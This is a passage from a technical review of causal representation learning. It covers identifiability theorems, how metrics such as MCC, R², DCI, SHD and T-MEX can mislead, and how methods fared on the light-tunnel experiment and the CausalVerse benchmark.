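Under this result, even when the graph is correct, a variable may stay mixed with its surrounding parents, meaning those parents that also directly affect all of its children. In the chain from lamp to sensor to buzzer, if the learner added some of the lamp's brightness to the recovered sensor reading, she would have to subtract it again in the buzzer's equation, which would create a new arrow from lamp to buzzer. A learner who looks for the sparsest explanation can therefore recover the reading on its own. The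 buzzer has no children, so the sensor counts as a surrounding parent, and the recovered buzzer variable may contain some of the reading.

Some results guarantee only recovery up to ancestors, meaning that each recovered variable may be mixed with any of its direct or indirect causes. The learner finds out which variables are upstream of which, but not which causes are direct. In the chain, she would know that the lamp influences the buzzer, but not whether it does so only through the sensor.

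It is unclear how much the theorem of Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues guarantees. Varıcı and colleagues list it as recovering all the variables and the full graph, whereas Ng and colleagues list it as recovery up to ancestors. Ng and colleagues say their table omits some assumptions, which might explain the difference. Until someone resolves it, it is safer to assume the weaker guarantee, recovery up to ancestors.

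### General environments

Soft interventions are more of a problem when the mixing is nonlinear, because a learner can then subtract f(Z1) itself from the reading, which removes the arrow from Z1 whether its effect is linear or nonlinear. This works only if f is the same in every environment, since otherwise no single function removes the arrow in all of them.

Ng and colleagues build on this kind of variation by allowing environments that contain soft or perfect interventions on any number of variables at once. The learner doesn't need to know the targets or which environments share them, and the mixing function can be any sufficiently smooth invertible function. But their theorem assumes that each variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, and that the environments vary enough. A second version of the theorem lets the size of the noise depend on the parents.

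Their proof starts from the method of Zhang, Xie and colleagues from the iVAE section, which finds the undirected network but not the directions of its arrows. Ng and colleagues get the directions from third derivatives of the log-density. Suppose the sensor's noise has variance 1. The second derivative of the log-density with respect to the reading is

−1

and with respect to the brightness it is

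−1 − f′(z1)² + (z2 − f(z1))·f″(z1)

The first expression is constant, so its derivatives are zero. This always happens for a variable without children in the additive-noise model. The second varies with the state of the scene if f is curved, so the learner can tell that the lamp has a child. If f is a straight line, both expressions are constant and the test can't distinguish cause from effect. The theorem therefore excludes models that are linear in every environment.

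Once the learner has found a variable without children, its neighbours in the network must be its parents. She draws the arrows from them to the variable, sets it aside and repeats the search among the rest. This gives her the full graph, and each recovered variable contains at most the true variable and its surrounding parents. For the chain, the older method could leave some of the reading in the recovered brightness. The new result rules this out, because the lamp has no parents.

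The extra information requires more environments. The lamp and sensor need at least eight instead of six, and the chain of three variables needs 14 instead of nine. These environments can arise without an experimenter, as different time periods do, but the mechanisms have to change in sufficiently different ways across them.

Ng and colleagues tested the method only on simulations with three variables. Their plots show a clear one-to-one match for two of the variables and a weaker match for the third, which, according to the theorem, can stay mixed with a parent.

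### Fewer environments and finite data

If each intervention targets only one variable, the number of environments must grow at least in proportion to the number of variables. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that when interventions can target several variables at once, about log n environments are enough for n variables, even if the learner doesn't know any of the targets. This is the best possible rate, because experimenters need about that many even when they can observe the variables directly and know the targets.

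The result applies to linear causal models with linear mixing and no measurement noise. An intervention must remove both the parents' influence on the target and the target's own noise, which in this model fixes the target at its average value. The theorem also requires data without interventions under two noise settings. Each variable has a ratio between its noise variances in the two settings, and no two variables can have the same ratio.

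For any two variables, some environment must also target the first but not the second, and another must target the second but not the first. With six interventional environments, an experimenter can satisfy this condition for up to 20 variables. It is stricter than the condition in CITRIS, where the learner knows the targets. For example, Lee and colleagues need three combinations of interventions to separate the lamp, sensor and buzzer, while CITRIS can do it with two because it allows one variable to be targeted every time another is.

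The method uses the geometry of pixel space. With linear mixing, each causal variable adds a fixed pixel pattern multiplied by the variable's value, so photographs of the lamp, sensor and buzzer fill a three-dimensional space. Fixing the lamp leaves a plane spanned by the sensor and buzzer patterns, and fixing the buzzer leaves a plane spanned by the lamp and sensor patterns. These planes meet in a line in the direction of the sensor's pattern.

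In general, the learner doesn't know which patterns each environment leaves in place, but she can work this out from the dimensions of the spaces that different combinations of environments share. She then intersects the right spaces to find each variable's pattern, up to scale, and uses the patterns to compute the variables from the photographs. Finally, she compares the two noise settings to find the combinations of variables that equal the noise terms, such as Z2 − Z1. These combinations give the graph, because a variable appears in another's combination only if there is an arrow between them.

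Lee and colleagues also calculate how the error shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose the learner has N photographs with p pixels each, and at most r variables remain free in any environment. Under regularity conditions, the average error in the patterns is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√(r · log(pN) / N)

Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes about four times as many photographs. The number of pixels has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. The method also recovers the exact graph with high probability if every arrow is stronger than a threshold proportional to n√(log(pN)/N), so detecting weak arrows among many variables takes a lot of data.

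According to Lee and colleagues, the only earlier paper to give error bounds for causal representation learning is *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2024). Its error shrinks as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of samples, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. The result also assumes linear mixing and uses interventions on one variable at a time. Neither bound applies to ordinary camera images, where the mixing is nonlinear.

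### Attempts at a common framework

Yao, Rancati and colleagues argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that many of these theorems share a common principle, which need not be causal. The learner starts with groups of data that she knows share some property, such as the distribution of certain hidden variables. She then looks for an encoder that keeps all the information about those variables and preserves the shared property. They prove that this recovers the variables as a block, separate from everything else, if mixing in any other variable would break the property. They report that 30 earlier results follow as special cases.

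One experiment tested the claim with a change that no real intervention could make. In a simulated chain from Z1 to Z2 to Z3, it replaced Z2 with independent random values but still computed Z3 from the old ones. In a real intervention, those old values would no longer exist. The theorem still applies because it assumes only that the distributions of Z1 and Z3 stay the same, and they do. A regression from the recovered block predicted Z1 and Z3 with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for Z2.

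The experiment supports their view that invariance identifies the variables, whether or not an intervention produced it. The do-intervention argument is similar, since a selected subset of ordinary photographs works as well as an experiment. The methods therefore apply more widely, but recovering the variables is not evidence that the data came from a causal intervention. The user generally has to know in advance which data share a property, and Yao and colleagues say that learning the graph requires further causal assumptions. Variables without such an invariance generally remain unidentified.

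*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework based on the log-density ratios from the worked example. In these models, an observed condition, such as a session number or an intervention, selects a distribution over hidden concepts, and the concepts generate the data. The paper proves that if two models fit the same data, some transformation of the concepts turns one into the other and preserves the log-density ratios between conditions. Proving identifiability then means showing that only harmless transformations, such as reordering and rescaling, preserve these ratios.

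The same ratios appear in the proofs for iVAE and in those of Buchholz, von Kügelgen, Varıcı and their colleagues. But the framework doesn't replace these proofs, because each still needs its own argument for why the ratios rule out harmful transformations. Those arguments use assumptions such as perfect interventions. The ratios also require positive densities in every environment, so this part of the framework doesn't directly cover interventions that fix a variable's value.

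Yi and colleagues also ask when models that agree on the observed conditions must agree on new ones. Suppose one folder shows the lamp with a higher variance and another shows the needle controlled by a random number generator. The log-density ratio for both interventions together is the sum of their separate ratios, because they replace different terms in the log-density. Any two models in the class that agree on these folders and on the untouched photographs must therefore also agree on the combination, even if nobody has photographed it. This argument doesn't cover a new kind of intervention, such as placing tinted glass over the sensor, unless the model assumes some relation between it and the interventions in the data.

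## How is recovery scored against the truth?

The theorems so far describe a perfectly trained encoder with unlimited data. To find out how close a real encoder comes, researchers usually generate data from variables they chose, run the encoder on the data, and compare the recovered values with the true ones. Most papers reduce this comparison to one or two numbers. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) surveyed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on R² and two on a disentanglement score called DCI. Papers that also estimate a causal graph usually score it with the structural Hamming distance.

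### Four common scores

Suppose there are n causal variables, m recovered coordinates and N test samples. To compute MCC, a researcher correlates every variable with every coordinate, ignores the signs, and pairs them one to one so that the average is as high as possible:

MCC = (1/n) · max_π Σ_i |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|

Here π assigns a different coordinate to each variable. With the ordinary Pearson correlation, MCC suits recovery up to permutation and rescaling but is too strict for elementwise recovery. If the lamp's brightness is standard normal and the encoder returns its cube, the correlation is 3/√15, or 0.77, although the encoder has lost no information and mixed no variables. The Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values and equals 1 in this case, so it suits elementwise recovery. A Pearson MCC of exactly 1 shows that each coordinate is a single variable, up to scale and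 shift. But trained encoders never reach exactly 1, and an encoder can score just below it while still mixing the variables a lot.

R² is the share of a variable's variance that a regression f can predict from the recovered values:

R² = 1 − Var(z_i − f(ẑ)) / Var(z_i)

If f is linear, R² suits affine recovery. A perfect score shows that each variable is a linear combination of the coordinates, but each coordinate may still mix several variables. For example, (Z1 + Z2, Z1 − Z2) scores 1. If f is flexible and sees only one block of coordinates, R² suits block-wise recovery. A perfect score then shows that the block contains the right variable, but it may contain others too. A flexible enough regression on the raw pixels would also score 1, because an invertible mixing function loses no information.

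R² and MCC can therefore differ widely for the same encoder. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on simulated images of physical processes. A contrastive method averaged an R² of 0.97 but an MCC of 0.43. The method is designed only for block-wise recovery, so the low MCC doesn't contradict its theory. R² can be negative when the regression predicts badly. Chen and colleagues report −6.77 for a method trained with the wrong scene labels, which means the errors had nearly eight times the variance of the variables.

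DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and papers often report only the disentanglement part. The researcher trains a model to predict each causal variable from all the coordinates, and records how important coordinate i was for predicting variable j. Dividing each coordinate's importances by their sum gives shares p_ij. The score for coordinate i is

D_i = 1 − H(p_i) / log n, where H(p_i) = −Σ_j p_ij · log p_ij

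The overall score is the average of the D_i, weighted by each coordinate's share of the total importance. If 90% of a coordinate's importance is for predicting the brightness and 10% for predicting the reading, its score is 0.53, and an even split scores 0. DCI suits elementwise recovery and, unlike MCC, also allows several coordinates per variable. A perfect disentanglement score shows that every coordinate the model relies on helps to predict only one variable, but not that every variable is present. It therefore has to be considered together with informativeness, the part of DCI that measures how accurate the predictions are.

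The structural Hamming distance, or SHD, compares two graphs. Let A_ij be 1 if the true graph has an arrow from variable i to variable j and 0 otherwise, and let Â be the same table for the estimated graph. Then

SHD = the number of pairs i < j for which (A_ij, A_ji) ≠ (Â_ij, Â_ji)

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the missing, extra and reversed arrows in the recovered graph, so a perfect graph scores 0. Some software counts a reversal as two errors instead of one. If each reversal counts once and the true graph is a chain from lamp to sensor to buzzer, a graph without any arrows scores 2, the same as a graph with both arrows reversed. SHD suits the classes that keep the variables separate, because reordering and elementwise maps don't change the arrows. If a theorem guarantees recovery of only the undirected network, researchers should compare undirected networks instead.

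An SHD of zero doesn't show that the recovered variables are correct. For example, suppose Z2 = Z1 + e and the recovered variables are Z1 and Z1 + Z2. The second equals 2·Z1 + e, so the arrow still runs from the first to the second. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, simulated 100 three-variable systems in which one recovered coordinate mixed two of the variables. LiNGAM still found the correct graph in 77 of them. They used very little noise, so the two mixed variables were nearly proportional to each other, and LiNGAM's success rate could be different in noisier systems.

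### How correlation hides mixing

Suppose an encoder returns the mixtures Z1 + Z2 and Z1 + 2·Z2, where Z1 and Z2 have variance 1 and correlation ρ. By a formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, the correlation between Z1 and a mixture a·Z1 + b·Z2 is

(a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ)

Swapping a and b in the numerator gives the correlation with Z2. The best matching pairs Z1 with the first mixture and Z2 with the second:

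| Correlation of Z1 and Z2 | Z1 with Z1 + Z2 | Z2 with Z1 + 2·Z2 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The encoder does the same thing in every row. The score rises because any sum of two strongly correlated variables resembles both of them. Even with an MCC of 0.98, the coordinate labelled "brightness" would move with the needle if somebody drove the needle with a random number generator. A reader who saw only the score would probably conclude, wrongly, that the encoder separates the brightness from the reading.

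The score doesn't always rise with correlation. For the mixtures Z1 + Z2 and Z1 − Z2, it falls from 0.71 at zero correlation to 0.60 at a correlation of 0.9, and approaches 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1. The subtraction cancels what the two variables share, and the remainder is only weakly correlated with either. Joshi and colleagues state as a general result that MCC approaches 1 for linear mixtures as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. This holds only if the weights don't cancel, and their appendix contains an exception in which the score falls to 0.33. Yao and colleagues write that MCC reaches its maximum of 1 for a linear mixture of causally related variables, but under the formula it can only approach 1.

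In the original lamp scene, the spurious ICA solution (Z1, e) has an MCC of 0.85 because the brightness matches perfectly and the sensor's error has a correlation of 0.71 with the reading.

R² doesn't change with correlation in this example, since both mixtures together always determine both variables. But it is hard to interpret as a check for whether a coordinate contains the wrong variable because, as Yao and colleagues put it, R² measures predictability, not identifiability. A coordinate that contains only the brightness predicts the reading with an R² of 0.5, because the lamp drives the sensor. If the variance of the sensor's error were 0.01 instead of 1, the R² would be 0.99.

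When testing CITRIS, Lippe and colleagues avoided this problem by computing their scores on images in which the causal variables were independent. In the table above, this means using the first row whatever the correlation in the training data. This approach requires a simulator or an experiment that can set the variables independently. It also tests the encoder on combinations that were rare in training, such as a bright lamp with a low reading, so a low score could mean either that the encoder mixes the variables or that it performs poorly on unfamiliar images.

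### Testing the scores themselves

When a trained encoder gets a surprising score, it is hard to tell whether the encoder or the metric is responsible. Joshi and colleagues therefore constructed encoders instead of training them. They drew the true variables from a chosen distribution and computed the recovered coordinates with a formula, so they knew exactly how well each encoder separated the variables. By default, they used five variables and 1,000 samples and averaged over five random seeds.

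They proposed four properties that a good score should have:

- The score of a given encoder doesn't depend on how strongly the causal variables are correlated.
- The score is 1 if the encoder recovers every variable that can vary freely, and lower if any of these is missing.
- Extra coordinates don't change the score if the encoder separates the variables as well as before.
- An encoder that ignores the data scores about zero.

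No score they examined has all four:

| Score | Unaffected by correlation | Detects missing variables | Unaffected by extra coordinates | Near zero for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | No | No | No | No |
| R² | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| DCI (disentanglement) | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

MCC can be high for pure noise because it picks the best matches. In a sample of N, the correlation between two unrelated quantities typically differs from zero by about 1/√N, and with m encoder coordinates, the matching can pick the largest of m such chance correlations for each variable. Joshi and colleagues estimate that this makes MCC at least about √(2·log m / N). In one experiment, the encoder produced noise with as many coordinates as variables and half as many as samples, and its MCC was 0.83.

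This value looks too high for the stated setting. With ten coordinates and 20 samples, the largest of ten chance correlations averages about 0.43, and the expected MCC can't be higher than that. Even with two coordinates and four samples, the limit is 0.67. Joshi and colleagues' own formula gives 0.48 for this ratio, and they attribute the difference to approximations that are poor in small samples. They may instead have computed the correlations on only part of the data. Even a score of 0.4 for noise would be misleading. They advise against trusting MCC when there are more than about 0.1 coordinates per sample, but by their formula the risk doesn't depend on the ratio alone. With 64 coordinates and 500 samples, just over the threshold, noise should score only about 0.13. R² stays near zero for noise because it tests the regression on samples not used to fit it.

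Joshi and colleagues then started with ten independent variables and kept only some of them, each in its own coordinate. MCC stayed at 1 even when nine of the ten were missing, because their version averages only over the matched pairs. If the average included all ten variables and counted the missing ones as zero, the score would be 0.1, so researchers need to state which version they used. R² fell roughly in proportion to the share of variables that remained.

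The paper proves that the DCI disentanglement score approaches 1 as the sample grows, no matter how many variables are missing. The missing variables have almost no importance for any coordinate, so they barely affect the weighted average. But the paper describes the experiment inconsistently, reporting in one place that the score stayed perfect with nine variables missing and in another that it declined steadily.

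Extra coordinates can raise or lower a score. In one test where every coordinate was a linear mixture of the variables, the DCI score was about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per variable and about 0.80 with ten, although the encoder was just as entangled. This is probably because, among many mixtures, a few happen to consist mostly of one variable, and the prediction model relies on those.

In another test, the encoder stored each variable z as sin(z) and cos(z). Together these determine an angle, but neither does alone. MCC was about 0.85 because it matches each variable to only one coordinate, and it fell to 0.65 for a similar code that spread each variable over ten coordinates. DCI stayed near 1. CITRIS stored angles such as an object's colour in much the same way, so an MCC computed on its individual coordinates would have underestimated how well it recovered the variables.

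### Which variables count as the truth?

All these scores compare the recovered variables with a list of true ones, but there can be more than one reasonable list. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with a resistor. Sensors record the circuit, and four quantities affect what they record: the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two physical laws connect them:

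R = R0·(1 + α·(T − T0))

V = I·R

Here R0 is the resistance at a reference temperature T0, and α describes how strongly the material's resistance depends on temperature. The temperature and the current determine the other two quantities, so only two of the four listed quantities can vary freely.

An encoder that returns only T and I has therefore lost nothing. Its MCC is 1 when scored against a list of T and I. When scored against all four quantities, its MCC is at most 0.5 if each coordinate can match only one variable and the two unmatched variables count as zero. An encoder that returns the voltage isn't wrong either, even though the current and the resistance determine it. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation.

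Whether an encoder has recovered everything also depends on which changes the data include. If an experimenter swaps in resistors with different values of R0, the temperature no longer determines the resistance, and three quantities can vary freely. An encoder that returns only T and I then misses the third. CITRIS's minimal causal variables similarly depend on the available interventions.

The scores detect some kinds of redundancy but not others. When one variable was the cube of another, R² with a nonlinear regression stayed close to 1 after the encoder dropped the redundant variable, as it should. When the redundant variable depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, R² fell as if the encoder had lost information. MCC stayed at 1, but Joshi and colleagues' version does so whichever variables are missing, so it can't distinguish a harmless omission from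 a real loss. They see this as a limitation of all existing scores. R² may have fallen because of the regression they used, since a flexible enough regression could learn to multiply the current by the resistance.

Redundant variables can also lower the score of a perfect encoder. If one variable is the cube of another and each has its own coordinate, a tree-based prediction model can use either coordinate to predict either variable. This spreads the importances over both coordinates and lowers the DCI score. A linear model avoids this because each variable is a linear function of its own coordinate. Two researchers can therefore get different DCI scores for the same encoder if they use different prediction models.

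### Testing what else a coordinate contains

A recovered coordinate can be correlated with the sensor's reading because it contains the reading, or because it contains the brightness, which affects the reading. Yao and colleagues designed a score, T-MEX ("test-based measurement exclusivity"), to distinguish between these cases. It compares photographs in which the other true variables are the same. Among photographs with equal brightness, a coordinate that contains only the brightness is unrelated to the reading, while a coordinate equal to Z1 + Z2 is still related to it.

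The calculation has three steps:

1. The researcher writes down which variables each recovered coordinate or block should contain. V_ij is 1 if block j should contain variable i, and 0 otherwise.
2. For each pair, she tests whether ẑ_j is independent of z_i given all the other causal variables. Ŵ_ij is 1 if the test rejects independence, and 0 otherwise.
3. She counts the disagreements:

T-MEX = Σ_i Σ_j 1(V_ij ≠ Ŵ_ij)

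The symbol 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A score of zero is best. Because the researcher chooses V, T-MEX can be used to score elementwise recovery, block-wise recovery, or a guarantee that leaves a variable mixed with some of its parents. The researcher needs samples with known true and recovered values, but doesn't need interventions.

T-MEX is only as good as its tests. Let α be the significance level, which limits how often a test reports a dependence that doesn't exist, and let β be the power, the probability that it detects one that does. For n variables, M blocks and L expected links, Yao and colleagues prove that an encoder that matches V satisfies

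E[T-MEX] ≤ α·(nM − L) + (1 − β)·L

if each test uses its own independent sample. For the lamp and sensor, n = M = L = 2. With α = 0.05 and perfect power, a correct encoder has an expected score of at most 0.1. The two mixtures in the correlation example would score 2, because the tests would find both unwanted links. If the tests detect a real dependence only half the time, the correct encoder's limit rises to 1.1, while the mixtures still score 2 on average. With still weaker tests, the two encoders become impossible to tell apart.

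No test removes this problem completely. Yao and colleagues cite a proof that when the conditioning variable is continuous, no valid test of conditional independence has power against every kind of dependence. The test in their experiments checks whether z_i improves the prediction of ẑ_j's mean, so it can miss a variable that changes only how widely ẑ_j varies.

In a simulation, they trained encoders to recover one of three hidden variables, Z1, which influences the other two. Model A was fully trained, model B had only 51 training steps, and model C was model A with 0.2·Z2 − 0.1·Z3 added to its output. The table shows averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples each:

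| Model | T-MEX | R² with Z1 | R² with Z2 | R² with Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C, deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Model A's T-MEX is close to 0.1, the value the formula allows for two unwanted links. Its R² values with Z2 and Z3 are high only because Z1 influences both. Model C does contain Z2 and Z3, but its R² values with them are lower than model A's, so a researcher who used R² to look for unwanted variables would wrongly prefer model C. The R² values would give the researcher reason to suspect model B, which predicts the wrong variables better than the right one.

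Yao and colleagues also applied T-MEX to 2,400 classifiers that detect grooming in videos of ants, in an experiment on the effect of exposure to a chemical. They tested whether each classifier's output still depended on the exposure after controlling for whether the ants were really grooming. Among classifiers with more than 80% accuracy, those with this unwanted dependence gave more biased estimates of the effect (p = 0.0047). All the classifiers used the same small set of videos, so their results weren't independent, and the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

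T-MEX also counts links without measuring their strength. With enough data, a good test will detect even a trace of the reading in the brightness coordinate, and the trace will count as much as an even mixture. In the comparison by Joshi and colleagues, T-MEX fully satisfied none of the four properties, and it failed on redundant variables and extra coordinates. The circuit's variables are redundant because any three of its four quantities determine the fourth. Once the test holds three fixed, the fourth can't vary, so a perfect encoder of all four would appear to contain none of them, and its T-MEX would be 4.

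### What a careful report includes

A reader can only judge a score if the paper states which ambiguities its theorem allows, how many variables, coordinates and samples the test used, and how strongly the variables were correlated. Joshi and colleagues recommend also computing every score for a random encoder of the same size, to show what chance alone produces. If there are more coordinates than variables, they suggest using several scores and including a comparison with one coordinate per variable. In their tests, MCC usually stabilized with about 100 samples, whereas DCI needed at least 500.

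For correlated variables, they recommend R². This suits a claim of affine recovery, but it can't support a claim that the encoder separates the variables, because every invertible linear mixture also has an R² of 1. To support that claim, a paper could report each coordinate's score with every variable on samples where the variables are independent. If such samples aren't available, the paper could use T-MEX, provided it names the test and estimates the test's power. Based on Model C, one way to estimate power is to add a known amount of another variable to a coordinate and measure how often the test detects it. A paper that reports a graph's SHD should also report a score for the variables. All the scores should cover several training runs, since Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed can matter more than the method.

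All of these scores require the true variables or the true graph. A good fit to the data can't replace them, because a spurious solution can fit just as well. Some researchers instead test whether a representation helps with a practical task, such as classifying real images. But Chen and colleagues point out that without known causal variables, nobody can tell whether an improvement comes from recovering them or from correlations that happen to help. To score an encoder on photographs of a real lamp and sensor, somebody would have to record the brightness and the reading separately. A sample of these measurements would be enough, but the score would apply to other photographs only if they were taken under similar conditions.

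## Do the methods work on data their authors did not design?

Researchers usually test a new method on data they generated to suit its assumptions. Lippe and colleagues, for example, built both the rendered scenes and the video game on which CITRIS did well. To test such methods on other data, Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge built a physical experiment simple enough that, in their view, any general method should succeed on it. They reported the results in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025).

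### The light tunnel

The apparatus is a long chamber with a light source at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarizers. A computer sets the five causal variables, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs and the polarizer angles θ1 and θ2. The observations are the camera's photographs and readings from sensors that measure light, electric current and the polarizers' angles.

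The physics is well understood. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the LEDs' brightness, except where the image is overexposed. The polarizers multiply the light by cos²(θ1 − θ2), so an angle of 45 degrees between them halves it and 90 degrees blocks nearly all of it.

Turning both polarizers by the same amount doesn't change this factor, so the dimming alone isn't enough to determine either angle. Gamella and colleagues nevertheless report that different inputs always give different images. The angles must therefore affect the images in some other way, probably through reflections from the polarizers' frames. They also trained a small network on 5,000 photographs labelled with the true inputs. It predicted the inputs of new photographs with an R² of 0.98 on one dataset and 0.91 on another. A network trained with labels has a much easier task than the methods under test, so this result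 shows only that the photographs contain the information needed to predict the inputs.

The photographs also contain noise, so two taken with identical inputs differ slightly. The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second, the camera adds its own errors, and the strength of both effects depends on the polarizers. To find out whether such details matter, Gamella and colleagues built a noise-free synthetic copy of the tunnel. Formulas produce its sensor readings, and a small neural network trained on about 109,000 real photographs produces its images.

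### Three methods, two versions of the data

Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, choosing among methods whose code they could obtain. They trained each method from five random starts.

The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues learns by comparing environments. It assumes a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, so the researchers drew the five inputs from such a model. They took 10,000 photographs without interventions and another 10,000 for an intervention on each input.

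The test of CITRIS used a sequence of 100,000 photographs. Green moved towards red's previous value, blue moved towards green's, and the second polarizer turned towards the first or away from it depending on whether blue was brighter than red. In 70% of the steps, an intervention set one input to a random value, and CITRIS received a record of which one.

| Method | Score | Real data | Synthetic copy |
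|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC (1 is best) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | Structural Hamming distance (0 is best) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | R² with the right variable (1 is best) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² with a wrong variable (0 is best) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the synthetic images. The researchers gave each estimated graph the same number of arrows as the true one and counted a reversed arrow as two errors, so a distance of 2 means that one arrow was reversed or misplaced. Choosing the number of arrows this way requires knowing the true graph. On the real photographs, about four arrows were wrong in each of the five runs, and the graphs differed greatly between runs. Changing the training settings didn't help much, since the best of 54 combinations scored only 0.36 for recovering the variables.

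CITRIS failed on both versions. If it had recovered just one of the five inputs perfectly, its average R² would have been about 0.2 or higher. Correlated inputs can't explain the high R² with a wrong variable, because the inputs were independent in the test photographs. The network therefore extracted some information from the images but stored it in the wrong block.

The third method, which Yao, Xu and colleagues published in 2024, compares different views of the same scene. In theory, it recovers, as a block, the variables that two views share and discards the rest. The photographs and the first two light sensors share the three colours, while the photographs and each angle sensor share one angle. The method recovered the colours moderately well, with an R² of 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue in one typical training setting. The R² was also 0.64 for the second polarizer's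 angle, which this block shouldn't contain. However, the inputs were correlated, so an encoder of the colours alone would also have predicted the angle to some extent.

The method did worse on the angles. In the same setting, the R² for each angle was only about 0.38 when the method compared the photographs with the matching angle sensor. This score averages the results of the photograph encoder and the sensor encoder. The sensor's reading is almost exactly a linear function of the angle, so a sensor encoder that passed the reading on unchanged would have brought the average to about 0.5, even if the photograph encoder had learned nothing. The actual score was lower, so training must have made the sensor encoder lose information it had received almost directly.

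### Violated assumptions or failed training?

A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, in which case even perfect training may give the wrong variables. It can also fail because training doesn't reach the solution the theorem describes. The synthetic copy helps distinguish these cases.

The evidence suggests that the contrastive method was hurt by a violated assumption. Its implementation assumes a mixing function without noise, and it worked much better on synthetic images without noise. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method has to detect small differences between environments, which noise hides. But their synthetic copy also smooths away fine detail, including some of the reflections from the frames, so noise isn't the only difference between the two sets of images. Adding realistic noise to the synthetic images would show which difference matters. The interventions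 may also have violated an assumption. The method's guarantee requires perfect interventions, which cut the target off from its parents, but the paper describes the interventions as shifts in the target's mean, which needn't do that. However, the same interventions produced the synthetic data, so they can't explain the gap between the two scores.

The multiview method's trouble with the angles seems to come from its training objective. Noise is an unlikely cause, because the method did no better on the synthetic data. When the researchers trained the same image encoder with labels, it predicted the angles with an R² of 0.99, so the network can extract them from the photographs.

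CITRIS probably failed in training too, though nobody has identified which part failed. Its theory allows for noise in the images, the input sequence followed its assumptions about time, and its results barely improved on the synthetic copy. Gamella and colleagues tried training for twice as long, using a simpler prior, matching the number of coordinates to the number of inputs, and fixing in advance which coordinates belonged to which variable. None of these changes helped. They suspect that one component's failure, such as missing a polarizer's angle, causes the others to fail. They suggest a simpler test in which only the three colours vary.

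### Limits of the test

Only the mixing function was real, because a computer drew the inputs from causal models the researchers had written. The experiment therefore can't show whether such models describe real causes. A method's failure in this test is also more informative than its success, since a method that recovers five inputs in a tunnel might still fail on a street scene.

The CITRIS result also has two limits. In the original experiments, Lippe and colleagues chose between trained models using a score that requires the true variables. Gamella and colleagues left this step out because a real user wouldn't have those values, and they saw no sign in their training scores that they had missed a better model as a result. They also ran only the standard version of CITRIS. The flow version was far better at recovering small visual details in the original experiments, and the polarizers'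 angles appear in the images as small details.

Since the test appeared, nobody seems to have published a reply to it or a successful attempt at recovering the inputs. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset, but to test how well a pretrained model predicts measurements from the tunnel using small samples from different environments.

### CausalVerse

CausalVerse, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in 2025, contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 simulated scenes. The scenes have between three and 129 causal variables each and show people in rooms, physical processes, robots at work and traffic. Users can change the simulation more easily than a physical tunnel, for example to add environments or record interventions.

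Chen and colleagues compared four methods on three image scenes without making the data fit any method's assumptions. All four used the same network architecture. The "contrastive" method in this comparison is not the one from Buchholz and colleagues. The theories behind it and the multiview method guarantee only block-wise recovery.

| Method | MCC, ball on a slope | MCC, cylinder on a spring | MCC, light refraction | Average MCC | Average R² |
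|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with labels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Sufficient Change had the highest average MCC. It separates hidden variables whose distribution changes across environments from those whose distribution stays the same, and it needs at least 2n + 1 environments for n changing variables. The scenes had only four, enough for one changing variable. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments, the MCC rose clearly, which suggests that having too few environments caused at least part of the earlier failure. Mechanism Sparsity assumes that the causal graph has few arrows, which the scenes didn't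 guarantee.

On images of people in rooms, Sufficient Change predicted slightly worse when it received one scene instead of four, but its predictions failed when the scene labels were incorrect (the R² of −6.77 mentioned in the previous section). The supervised network stayed stable throughout.

Five methods for time series did worse on videos of falling objects and a robot, with MCCs between 0.17 and 0.25. iVAE scored about 0.19 on both scenes, compared with more than 0.95 on the artificial data in its original paper. IDOL, which Li, Shen and colleagues designed to handle effects within a time step, scored highest at 0.25.

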